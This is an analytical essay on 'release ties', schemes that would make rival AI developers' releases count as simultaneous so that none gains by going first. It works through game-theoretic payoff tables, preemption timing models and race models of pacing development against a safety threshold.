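# Engineered ties: shared release timing among AI developers

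## What a release tie is and what it is meant to change

A release tie is an arrangement that treats rival AI developers' releases as simultaneous, so that none of them gains by being first. A release makes an AI system available to users outside the developer, either fully or in a limited preview. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China, compete partly on timing. A developer that releases before its rivals may win customers, data or attention that it would not have won a month later. Economists call this a first-mover advantage. It gives developers a reason to release before they have finished testing, and a release tie is meant to remove that reason. No such agreement among AI developers is publicly known.

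The idea assumes that more testing time would be worth having. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* cites Financial Times reporting that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but that some had less than a week with o3, a later model. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators falling behind the pace of development while their computing costs rose sharply. These accounts make it plausible that another month of testing would have found something, though neither proves that the wish to be first shortened the tests.

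### Two developers and one date

Suppose two developers, A and B, have comparable systems nearly ready. Each would be better off with another month of testing, and they agree that neither will release before a set date one month away. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each pair.

| | B waits | B goes early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A goes early** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

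If B waits, A gets 10 by waiting and 14 by going early. If B goes early, A gets 4 by waiting and 7 by going early. Going early gives A more in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both go early and get 7, although both would have preferred to wait as agreed and get 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the same name for the developers' wider predicament over slowing down.

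If the lone early mover's payoff is cut from 14 to 9, neither developer has a reason to break the agreement when it expects the other to wait, because waiting gives it 10 and going early gives it 9. The payoff can fall below 10 because a developer that goes early and gains nothing by being first still ends up with a less tested system. If the payoff fell only to 11, going early would still be better for each developer whatever the other did, and the agreement would fail as before.

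Even at 9, though, a developer that expects its rival to go early still does better by going early too, since 7 beats 4. Waiting together and rushing together are both stable, and what each developer believes about the other decides between them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general way to work out how much trust this takes. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's waiting. A should wait if

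10p + 4(1 − p) > 9p + 7(1 − p),

which holds only when p is above 3/4. With the original 14 in place of the 9, no value of p is high enough. Several rivals make the condition harder to meet. If one early mover is enough to spoil the wait, and A gives each of three rivals an independent 90 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all three wait is about 73 percent, just short of what A needs.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, and two of them correspond to separate cells of the table. "Low Advantage" means that a developer gains little by defecting (breaking or evading the agreement) when the other cooperates. In the table, the defecting developer's payoff is 14. "Low Exposure" means that a developer loses little by cooperating when the other defects. The cooperating developer's payoff is then 4. A fine on early release would lower the 14 and leave the 4 unchanged.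 An arrangement that made the order of release irrelevant would also protect the developer that waited. If that developer's payoff rose from 4 to 6, A could justify waiting with only an even chance that B would wait too.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a fuller model with the same division. Two firms each choose whether to deploy immediately or spend a first period testing, and the model assumes that a firm which deploys first with a safe product keeps more than half the market afterwards. A premature race is the only equilibrium for some parameter values and one of several for others. The paper calls the second case "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. A tie that only weakens the first-mover advantage could move developers from the first case to the second and still leave them racing. All this concerns a single release, and repeated play can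 itself restrain developers from racing.

### Three ways to make a tie

Developers, or someone with authority over them, could build a tie in three ways:

- A common date fixes one day before which no party may release. Example: A and B agree that neither will release before 1 March.
- A tie window ignores the order of releases that fall within one set period. Example: a government buyer treats every system released in March as having arrived together.
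- A trigger with grace period lets one party's notice of readiness start a fixed wait, after which all may release. Example: A gives notice on 3 March, and from 2 April both A and B are free to release.

Under a common release date, a firm can gain a lot by releasing slightly early. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models release as a game in which the earlier firm takes a share α of the market, the later firm takes 1 − α, and firms that release at the same moment take half each. If α is 0.7, a firm that releases one day early raises its share from 50 to 70 percent and gives up only one day of testing.

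A tie window removes that jump inside the period but leaves it at the edge. In the example above, a release on 28 February still beats one in March. The window also works only if someone other than the developers ignores the order of releases within it. A buyer or a standards body can decide to disregard who came first in March, but millions of separate customers will not.

The trigger can lead developers to race to give notice instead of racing to release. Qi analyses a mandatory wait between announcing that a system is finished and releasing it, and finds that firms announce sooner and end up releasing worse systems. That result assumes that development stops at the announcement and that each firm's place in the market depends on its own announcement. The second assumption does not hold if the trigger frees every party to release on the same day. A developer that gives notice then gains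 no advantage over a rival that is also ready, but it still gains one over a rival that is not, so it has a reason to give notice while the rival is behind. It matters at least as much whether developers may continue testing during the wait, because the grace period adds time for testing only if they may.

### What a tie leaves alone

Developers that tie their release dates can still compete on capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates how buyers choose among models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to systems from most major developers. In its calibration, a developer that matches its rivals in capability holds 27 percent of the market. A modest lead in capability (0.3 standard deviations across the models on sale) raises that share to 46 percent, and an equal shortfall lowers it to 14 percent. Two developers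 that release on the same day could therefore win very different shares, so a release tie keeps most of the incentive to build the better system. Askell and colleagues make the general point that companies can agree not to compete on safety and still compete in research.

A release tie also differs from a pause, because training continues under a tie, and so does internal deployment, a developer's own use of its system. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers halt together when one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. A tie differs too from pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier capabilities across developers, because it changes when outsiders get a system rather than what developers build. Employees in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026)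 and lawmakers in a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) were still only asking for pacing.

### Where the advantage of going first might come from

How much a tie could achieve depends on why releasing first is an advantage. Some of the possible reasons depend on the release date much more than others.

| Source | Why going first might pay | Could a release tie reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
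| Customers | Users build their work around the first adequate system and stay | Yes, where the systems are comparable |
| Data | Early users' prompts and corrections improve the next version | Partly: the head start goes, a larger user base still counts |
| Talent | Researchers prefer the apparent leader | Slightly: they may judge by more than release dates |
| Investors | Capital follows the apparent leader | Partly |
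| Standards | Regulators or large buyers settle on whatever is in use first | Yes, if those who choose agree to wait |
| Faster research | An unreleased system helps to build its successor | No |

The best evidence comes from customers' behavior, and it suggests that a frontier model can keep many of its early users even as its share of revenue falls sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, reports that about 40 percent of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher rate than among later users. Both findings can be true because the market was growing so fast. Zhang and colleagues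 estimate that total revenue rose about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year.

*State of AI* attributes the loyalty to being the first model to solve a customer's problem. That depends partly on capability, so a tie matters only if both systems solve the problem, in which case they would presumably split those customers. A short delay also doesn't seem to keep a developer from leading in sales. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, though its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. But OpenRouter's buyers can switch models by changing one string of text, and the data omits large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly.

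Delay also costs developers money, largely regardless of the order in which they release. According to a commentary posted by Willison (2026), developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do so. This is a strong objection to waiting alone but a weaker one to waiting together. The period ends when rivals release something better, so a shared delay that also held back those later models would postpone the period without shortening it. Developers outside the agreement could still shorten it by releasing better models on their original schedule.

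*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around two Chinese releases. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its rival Zhipu AI fell 35 percent in two days. Other news was also moving prices, including a repricing of semiconductor stocks, and Taboga treats the figures as descriptive. Even if the release caused the whole drop, investors were reacting to a strong new competitor, which a shared release date would not have prevented. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, prices moved mainly from the fourth day onward, once adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. Investors who respond that slowly may not care much which of two developers released a day earlier.

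Choi and colleagues describe a data loop in which use improves a model and the improved model attracts more use. They also cite work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the loop is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when learning soon levels off. The case for advantages in talent and standards is weaker. Askell and colleagues reason that a first mover can secure scarce researchers and hardware. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory dilemmas for testing AI models, includes a developer who fears that regulators will standardise on whichever system gains early adoption, but the scenario is invented and isn't evidence that regulators behave this way.

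A release tie does not stop a developer from using a better in-house system to speed up its research. The developer can use that system to write code and run experiments for the next one, whether or not outsiders have access. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a lag between building a capability and deploying it, and shows that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A release tie could lengthen that lag if the common date is distant.

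The advantage may also be small or negative. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction, and that some scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of going first. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms sometimes wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's deployment, and in those cases there is no rush for a tie to prevent.

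### Preemption problems and coordination problems

The two versions of the payoff table represent two kinds of problem. With 14 in the corner, developers face a preemption problem, in which going first is an advantage, so each wants to move earlier than it would otherwise choose. With 9, they face a coordination problem, in which going alone is a disadvantage and each would gladly wait if it were sure the other would too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, where they diverge.

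Game theorists call the table with 9 a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each chase a hare instead for fear that the others will. Reassurance, such as a public promise or visible preparation for the agreed date, may be enough to solve it, because a developer that believes the promise has no reason to exploit it. A preemption problem is harder because the same promise creates an opportunity, and whoever breaks it gets 14. A release tie is meant to turn a preemption problem into a stag hunt. For this to work, the tie must actually reduce the prize for going first, and developers must have enough trust to settle on waiting.

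The distinction also limits what can be learned from other fields. Firms that switch to a new technical standard on the same day usually lose by switching alone, so their success is weak evidence of how rivals would act if they could profit from a head start. News embargoes are a closer comparison because an outlet can gain by publishing early, but the outlets have information that someone else gave them, while an AI developer keeps its unfinished system to itself. Drug regulation has rules for same-day filings with large sums at stake, but AI developers have no equivalent regulator. Records from trading, science and hiring show how people behave when a prize depends on who acts first, but an exchange, a journal or a clearing house usually sets the terms.

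Formal models can isolate the release decision, but their results depend on quantities such as Qi's α, which no one has measured for a shared AI release. In laboratory experiments, real people face known payoffs, but the stakes are far lower than a developer's. AI developers' own releases involve the right parties and products, but there is no tie to observe. Antitrust law bears on whether competitors may agree on release dates, which is a separate question from whether they would keep to them.

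## Timing models: when firms will release together

The payoff table gave each developer one choice, to wait or to go early. In practice, a developer picks a date, watches its rival in the meantime, and can respond if the rival moves. Economists study such decisions with timing games, in which each player chooses when to make a single irreversible move. In the classic one, from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), two identical firms decide when to adopt a technology whose adoption cost falls over time. Smirnov and Wait use the same kind of model for product launches in *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (2013), with the example of Apple and Samsung choosing when to launch a phone. For AI, release takes the place of adoption, and the falling cost represents whatever a developer gains by waiting, such as having fewer faults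 to repair afterwards.

### Leading, following and releasing together

Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, gives an open restatement of the model. A firm's revenue at any moment depends on who has released so far. Three payoffs follow for each date t, supposing that nobody has released before t:

- L(t) is the payoff to leading: the firm releases at t and its rival follows at whatever date suits the rival best.
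- F(t) is the payoff to following: the rival releases at t and the firm follows when it suits it best.
- M(t) is the payoff to each firm if both release at t.

At first, the follower's payoff F is above the leader's payoff L, because releasing is still so costly that each firm would rather let the other go first. Later, L rises above F and both firms want to lead, until the date when a follower would choose to release anyway. From then on, a rival would answer any release at once, so the three payoffs are equal and releasing first brings no advantage.

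*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg 2015) illustrates the model with two numerical examples. Both use a discount rate of 2 percent per unit of time and a release cost whose present value is e^(−0.1t), which starts at 1 and shrinks over time. The top half of the table gives the revenues, and the bottom half gives the resulting dates and payoffs.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of each firm before any release | 0 | 0.006 |
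| Revenue of a firm whose rival alone has released | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue of a firm that alone has released | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Revenue of each firm after both have released | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Best payoff from leading | 0.358, at date 15.0 | 0.410, at date 22.9 |
| Best payoff from joint release | 0.283, at date 26.5 | 0.419, at date 35.2 |
| Outcome if the firms race | 0.283 each, first release at 7.2 | 0.352 each, first release at 13.1 |

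### Why the threat of preemption brings the release forward

In case 1, a firm with a guaranteed right to go first would release at 15.0 and earn 0.358, and its rival would follow at 26.5 and earn 0.283. Without the guarantee, the rival would do better by releasing first at 14.9, so the other firm would prefer 14.8, and so on. The first release moves earlier until it reaches 7.2, where the leader also earns 0.283 and neither firm prefers one role to the other.

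Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. At date 15.0, leading was worth 0.075 more than following, but the race to release first eliminated that advantage. The first firm to release waited less than half as long as a leader would have if no rival could release before it.

A partial tie can still delay the first release. If the lone releaser's revenue in case 1 falls from 0.030 to 0.022, the firms still race, but the first release moves from time 7.2 to time 13.1.

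### When a late joint release is also stable

Let a be the best date for leading and j the best date for releasing together. A joint release at j is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, when

M(j) ≥ L(a).

The reasoning is short. A firm that expects its rival to hold until j can do no better by breaking away than L(a), so if M(j) is at least as large it may as well wait. In case 1 the condition fails, since 0.283 is below 0.358. In case 2 the two payoffs are

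M(t) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.02t)) + 0.6e^(−0.02t) − e^(−0.1t)

L(t) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.02t)) + 1.1(e^(−0.02t) − 0.589) + 0.353 − e^(−0.1t).

The first term in each formula is the old revenue up to the release. In L(t), the next term is the revenue from being alone on the market until the follower arrives at 26.5, and 0.353 is the shared revenue after that. M peaks at 0.419 and L at 0.410, so the condition holds and joint release is stable at 35.2. For the same reason, it is stable at any earlier date back to about 28.0.

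The two cases differ in the size of the prize, and only in case 2 do the firms have existing revenue that a rival's release would destroy. Steg shows more generally that if a rival's release takes nothing from a firm that has yet to release, the firms cannot sustain a late joint date once leading has any advantage. Waiting then never improves a firm's position as a follower, so a firm's payoff from joint release can never exceed what it would have earned by following earlier, and leading earns more than that. The result assumes that the order of release stops mattering once both systems are out. In AI, two developers with profitable current models have revenue to protect by waiting together, but a newcomer has no sales to lose and is more likely to break a common date.

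The margin in case 2 is also thin. If the lone releaser's revenue rises from 0.022 to 0.025, the best payoff from leading slightly exceeds the payoff from joint release, and the agreement fails.

The race is also stable when joint release is stable. In case 2, the firms could end up racing, with the first release at 13.1 and a payoff of 0.352 each, although each would have received about 19 percent more if both had waited. This is the stag hunt again, except that the firms choose dates instead of yes or no. Steg also finds equilibria in between, in which the firms plan a late joint release but each thinks the other might release at any moment. That risk is just large enough to make releasing early as good as waiting, so the firms only sometimes reach the joint date.

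### How a short delay can undo the agreed date

The joint release date is stable only if firms can respond to each other instantly. When Steg lets firms move only at separate points in time, however close together, late joint release is no longer an equilibrium.

Case 2 shows why. Suppose a firm can respond to a release only one unit of time later. If both plan to release at 35.2, a firm that moves one unit early has the market to itself for that unit and earns 0.424 instead of 0.419. Its rival can work this out and would rather move earlier still, so the agreed date moves earlier step by step to about 26.5. But a joint release at 26.5 earns each firm only 0.406, less than the 0.410 from leading at 22.9, so the firms are then back in the ordinary race.

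Each step gains very little, though. The first step is worth about 1 percent of the payoff with a lag of one unit, and about 0.1 percent with a lag of a tenth of a unit. Firms that ignore gains that small could keep to the joint date, as Steg notes. A developer with a reputation to lose might well ignore 0.1 percent. If a rival needs months to respond, the temptation to break from the joint date is much greater.

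### Three or more firms

Fudenberg and Tirole found that rents need not equalize with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (2014) shows that with three or more firms, preemption alone can make several of them move on the same day.

Suppose a third firm joins case 1, and each firm that has released earns 0.050 when it is alone on the market, 0.030 when there are two and 0.012 when there are three. Being second is much better than being third, so the firms race for second place and the second release comes at 7.2. A firm could have the market to itself for a while by releasing earlier, but the cost of releasing is falling so fast at 7.2 that this would add more cost than revenue. Two firms therefore release together at 7.2.

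Firms can release at the same time with no agreement and no extra time for testing. Two AI developers that launch on the same day may have cooperated or raced each other to the same date, and an observer cannot tell which from the dates alone.

### Uncertain returns

Uncertainty about demand gives firms a reason to wait, because a firm that waits can see how demand develops. Whether uncertainty also helps firms wait together depends on how long the first firm to release keeps its advantage.

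Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, work out when joint investment is stable if returns fluctuate randomly. In one of their examples, a firm alone on the market earns 100, two firms that enter together earn 80 each, and two that enter separately end up with 75 for the leader and 60 for the follower. Only staggered entry is stable when volatility is below about 34 percent, but above that joint entry is stable too. Their numerical results also suggest that no amount of uncertainty makes joint entry stable if the leader's lasting advantage is large relative to the payoff from entering together.

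In the numerical examples in Thijssen (2012), *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*, higher volatility widens the range of conditions in which firms try to preempt each other. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because uncertainty can make a joint release date possible and also make preemption more common where firms fail to settle on one. So uncertainty about demand for AI does not by itself favour a tie.

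*Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) gives some support to the idea that firms cooperate too little on timing. It models two firms that each benefit when the other also adopts. In the model, firms acting separately sometimes stagger their adoption when adopting together would be better for the pair, but they never adopt together when staggering would be better.

### Binding dates

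In an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, each firm commits to a date in advance. This removes preemption, but identical firms still choose different dates. Smirnov and Wait explain that committing at the start is equivalent to being unable to see the rival's move, since a firm cannot react in either situation. In case 1, one firm commits to 15.0 and the other to 26.5, and they earn 0.358 and 0.283 respectively.

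In case 1, the firms would have little reason to sign a contract binding both to a single release date. The best common date, 26.5, gives each firm a payoff of 0.283, exactly what each gets in the race. They would earn more in total by agreeing who goes first and sharing the proceeds. But the contract would delay the first release from 7.2 to 26.5, and a government that cared about testing might value those 19 units of time highly. In case 2, the firms would sign willingly, because the contract gives each a payoff of 0.419, more than either role yields when they commit separately.

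### Repeated releases

Even in a single contest, the firm that releases first faces a kind of punishment, because its rival's release ends its time alone on the market. For this reason, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2011), in *Characterizing Coordination in Investment Timing*, treat joint investment as tacit collusion. They find that it becomes more likely when the second firm can follow sooner. In case 2, if learning from the leader cut the follower's cost by a fifth, the follower would arrive at 23.7 instead of 26.5, and the best payoff from leading would drop from 0.410 to 0.394.

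AI developers release one system after another, so a firm that breaks an agreement also puts later rounds at risk. Suppose A and B face the original payoff table in every round. Each waits as long as both have always waited, and after any defection both go early for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Waiting forever is worth 10/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 14 now and 7 in every later round. The tie holds if

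10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 7δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 7) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

When rounds are only months apart, interest hardly matters, so δ is mostly the chance that another comparable round will take place. A chance slightly above 50% is enough, but the requirement rises quickly under less generous assumptions.

The simplest problem is slow detection. A developer might, for example, quietly give a few large customers early access. If it collects 14 in each of three rounds before its rival can respond, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 4/7, so δ must be at least 0.83.

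The minimum discount factor also rises with the number of firms. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, analyses firms that agree on a high price when any one of them could undercut the rest and take the whole market. With n equal firms, the discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n, so the minimum rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.75 for four. With two unequal firms, the one with the smaller market share s needs at least 1 − s. A firm with a fifth of the market would need at least 0.8, because it has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards. The exact thresholds do not apply to release dates, since a day's lead rarely captures a whole market, but the smaller firm probably still has the stronger temptation to cheat.

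#### When one release may decide the contest

A developer that expects the next release to settle the contest has no later cooperation to lose, so it compares only 14 with 10 and goes early. The same happens if everyone knows which round is the last. Both developers will go early in that round whatever has happened before, so going early in the previous round loses them no later cooperation, and they do so there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

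A partial chance of a decisive lead does much of the same damage. Let q be the probability that a defection secures the lead for good, so that the defector keeps earning 14 in every round. With probability 1 − q the usual punishment follows. The tie then needs

δ ≥ 4/(7(1 − q)).

At q = 0.25, the required patience is 0.76. Once q passes 3/7, or about 43 percent, no developer is patient enough. The outcome depends on what the developers believe, so a tie could fail because its parties expect a decisive release that never comes.

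Repeated contests also need not be between equals each time. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied a series of technology adoptions by two firms that compete fiercely on price, and found that the same firm makes every adoption, so the firm left behind has no future rounds worth protecting. The result need not hold when competition is milder, and AI systems differ enough that price competition between them is probably milder.

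#### When the parties can start talking again

Ivaldi and colleagues require that a punishment hurt the defector enough and that the others still want to carry it out after the defection. If the developers can talk, releasing early forever fails the second condition, because after a breach both earn 7 a round by carrying out the punishment and would earn 10 by forgiving the breach. Each can foresee that they would have reason to agree to forgive a breach before deciding whether to defect.

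The threat of punishment works only if the firms wait long enough before cooperating again. A defector gains 4 at once and loses 3 in each round of punishment. If cooperation resumes after one round, a firm comes out ahead by defecting at any discount factor (δ). Two rounds of punishment deter defection only if δ is at least 0.76, and three if δ is at least about 0.65.

The parties could instead agree on a punishment that benefits the injured side. The defector would have to wait during the next round while its rival releases early, giving the rival a payoff of 14 and the defector 4. The rival would then have no reason to renegotiate, and the threat would deter defection if δ is at least 2/3. But the punishment allows another hurried release, and the tie exists to prevent those.

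### What the models take for granted

Fudenberg and Tirole assume identical firms, but AI developers are rarely equally ready to release. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start lets one firm shut out its rivals, unless a firm that is behind can leapfrog into the lead. In Steg's analysis of firms with unequal costs, a weaker firm with a large enough disadvantage never wants to race for the lead, so the stronger firm has no one to preempt. A tie would then delay the stronger developer when there was no rush to prevent.

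The firms also know how capable their rivals are. Hendricks drops this assumption in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, where each firm is unsure whether its rival can innovate at all. This uncertainty is realistic for AI developers, which can test a rival's released systems but have to guess at its unreleased ones.

Another assumption is that rivals can see and respond to every move immediately. Rivals can see a public AI release within minutes, but a developer whose own system needs two more months of work cannot respond that day. In the unravelling argument, this delay counts as a two-month detection lag, even if the developer read the announcement immediately. Confidential previews lengthen the lag further.

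Finally, the first firm to move in these models cannot reverse its move, which adds to the value of going first because the rival has to plan around a permanent competitor. AI developers can withdraw a system that runs on their own servers, but they cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded. If a regulator or the other parties could force a withdrawal, releasing a hosted system early would be worth less and a tie would be easier to keep. If only the developer can decide to withdraw, an early release may be more tempting, because the developer can retreat if something goes wrong and perhaps keep some of the customers it gained.

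## Race models: hidden development and shared disaster risk

The timing models assume a product that is almost ready and cover only when each firm will release it. They leave out how hard the firms work before that point and what damage the work could do. A release tie might affect both. A developer that gains less by being first may test more carefully, but it may also race just as hard and keep the results to itself.

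### When a tie lowers effort

Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives* (1983), studied contests in which workers' pay depends on who produces more, and output depends partly on luck. They showed that an employer can usually improve such a contest by declaring a winner only if one worker is ahead by a set margin. Workers then bear less risk, and a small margin hardly weakens their incentive to work. That incentive depends on how likely a little extra effort is to change the result, and therefore on how often luck leaves the two workers almost exactly the margin apart.

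Suppose two developers work equally hard to release first, and only luck separates their release dates, with a normally distributed gap whose standard deviation is 60 days. A rule that treated gaps of up to 12 days as ties would produce a tie about 16 percent of the time but leave 98 percent of the incentive to finish sooner. Extending the margin to 120 days would produce a tie about 95 percent of the time and leave 14 percent of the incentive. These figures don't depend on the value of a tie, because raising it reduces the benefit of winning instead of tying by as much as it increases the benefit of tying instead of losing. So if luck in research regularly moves release dates by months, a margin of a week or two will do little to relieve the rush.

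The results are less regular when luck plays no part. In an all-pay auction, whoever spends more wins the prize, and both sides lose what they spent. Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson (2016), in *All-Pay Auctions with Ties*, study the case where two players tie unless one outspends the other by more than a set margin. If the prize is 100 and a tie pays each player 50, each player spends 50 on average when there is no margin. With a margin of 50 or more, both spend nothing, because beating a rival who spends nothing would cost more than 50 and add only 50 to the tie payment. With a margin of 40, their formulas give average spending of 10.

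A generous tie prize can have the opposite effect. If a tie pays each player 70, average spending is about 14 with a margin of 22 but about 61 with a margin of 20. The higher figure is more than the players would spend if ties were impossible. They spend most of it to stay within the margin, because a player that falls outside it loses the 70. Two AI developers could each earn that much from a tie if having two suppliers made the market larger.

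People in a laboratory showed some of the same irregularity. In *Behavior in All-Pay Auctions with Ties*, Gelder, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) found that when a tie paid half the prize, spending neither rose nor fell steadily as the margin grew, and at some margins it could exceed spending in the standard auction.

*Contests with Ties* (Cohen and Sela, 2007) reaches a simpler result by allowing only whole-number efforts. If players tie only when their efforts are equal, any tie prize below half the winning prize leaves effort unchanged. Also counting efforts one unit apart as ties lowers effort slightly. For a prize of 10 that the players share equally in a tie, average effort falls from 4.5 to 4 in the equilibria the paper compares. Gelder and colleagues point out that whole-number steps create different incentives from continuous effort. An AI developer can vary its spending almost continuously.

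A tie therefore lowers effort most reliably when the margin is wide compared with what a developer would gain by winning outright. Whether lower effort is good depends on the kind of effort. A developer can finish sooner by hiring more engineers or by testing less, and both count as the same kind of effort in these contests.

### Capability, safety and a shared disaster

In these contests, each player bears the burden of only their own effort, but in models of AI races, one developer's haste also endangers everyone. In an early example, *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), developers sacrifice safety for speed because they want to finish first. Each developer makes that choice only once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes, so the model cannot show whether a developer would slow down after seeing its rival do so.

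*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms adjust their speed at any time. The model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past development, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.
- A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed.
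- While the frontier is above the threshold, disaster can strike at any moment. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which it does so. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

The paper compares racing, in which firms develop at full speed forever, with pacing, in which they stay level with each other and advance only as fast as the safety threshold. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader decides how soon to slow down and let it do so.

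Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a hazard that is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. A hazard of 0.6 then means a 45 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, each firm expects the following discounted profit, measured against its current rate of profit:

Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

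The paper's main theorem divides the possible hazards into three ranges, which for these numbers are:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The cutoffs come from the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to the threshold speed, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and escapes the hazard. If a leader slows alone, it loses (1 − g)α = 1, because its rival no longer slows in return. A hazard between 0.5 and 1 therefore justifies slowing together but not alone.

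This middle range has the structure of a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The paper illustrates this with a hazard that rises with distance from the threshold, set so that racing still gives 0.345. A leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then resumes, gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed.

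Below 0.5, each firm prefers that both race, even after counting the chance of losing all its profits, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. The public might still want one, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. The paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the wider harm.

Faster progress on safety also discourages racing, because firms give up less by pacing when they can advance almost at full speed without danger. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.6 moves from the middle range into the range where racing is no longer an equilibrium.

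The firms also have to pause early, because in this model a pause does not remove danger until the threshold catches up with what they have already built. At a hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other will pause only if the threshold can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If catching up would take longer, continuing to race is worth more to them than waiting in danger.

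### How a hidden lead undermines pacing

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. The paper then adds a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, a new capability earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival, so L delays detection as well as release.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival notices only when a system first appears ahead of the agreed pace, L units of time later. By then the cheating firm has built an extra lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then switches to full speed too, but it cannot go faster than the cheating firm, so the lead lasts until a disaster occurs.

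With the numbers above, the payoff from cheating works out as

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

If L is zero, this equals the payoff from an open race, since the rival responds at once. As L grows, it approaches 1/(1.5 + λ), the payoff from racing against a rival that never finds out. Pacing holds as long as B(L) is at most 0.4.

| Hazard | Payoff from an open race | Payoff if the rival never finds out | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
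|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is only slightly better than an open race, so a small hidden lead makes cheating worthwhile. At the longest tolerable lag, this lead raises the cheating firm's later profits by about 4 percent compared with an open race. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms have more to lose from a race, so the lead must raise those profits by about 36 percent to make cheating worthwhile.

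The lags do not convert naturally into weeks or months. If one unit of time were a year, the lags would be about 32 days at a hazard of 0.6 and seven months at 0.9, but a discount rate of 3 would then make a dollar of next year's profit worth only five cents today. The example shows how sharply the tolerable lag depends on the hazard, but it is not an estimate for real developers.

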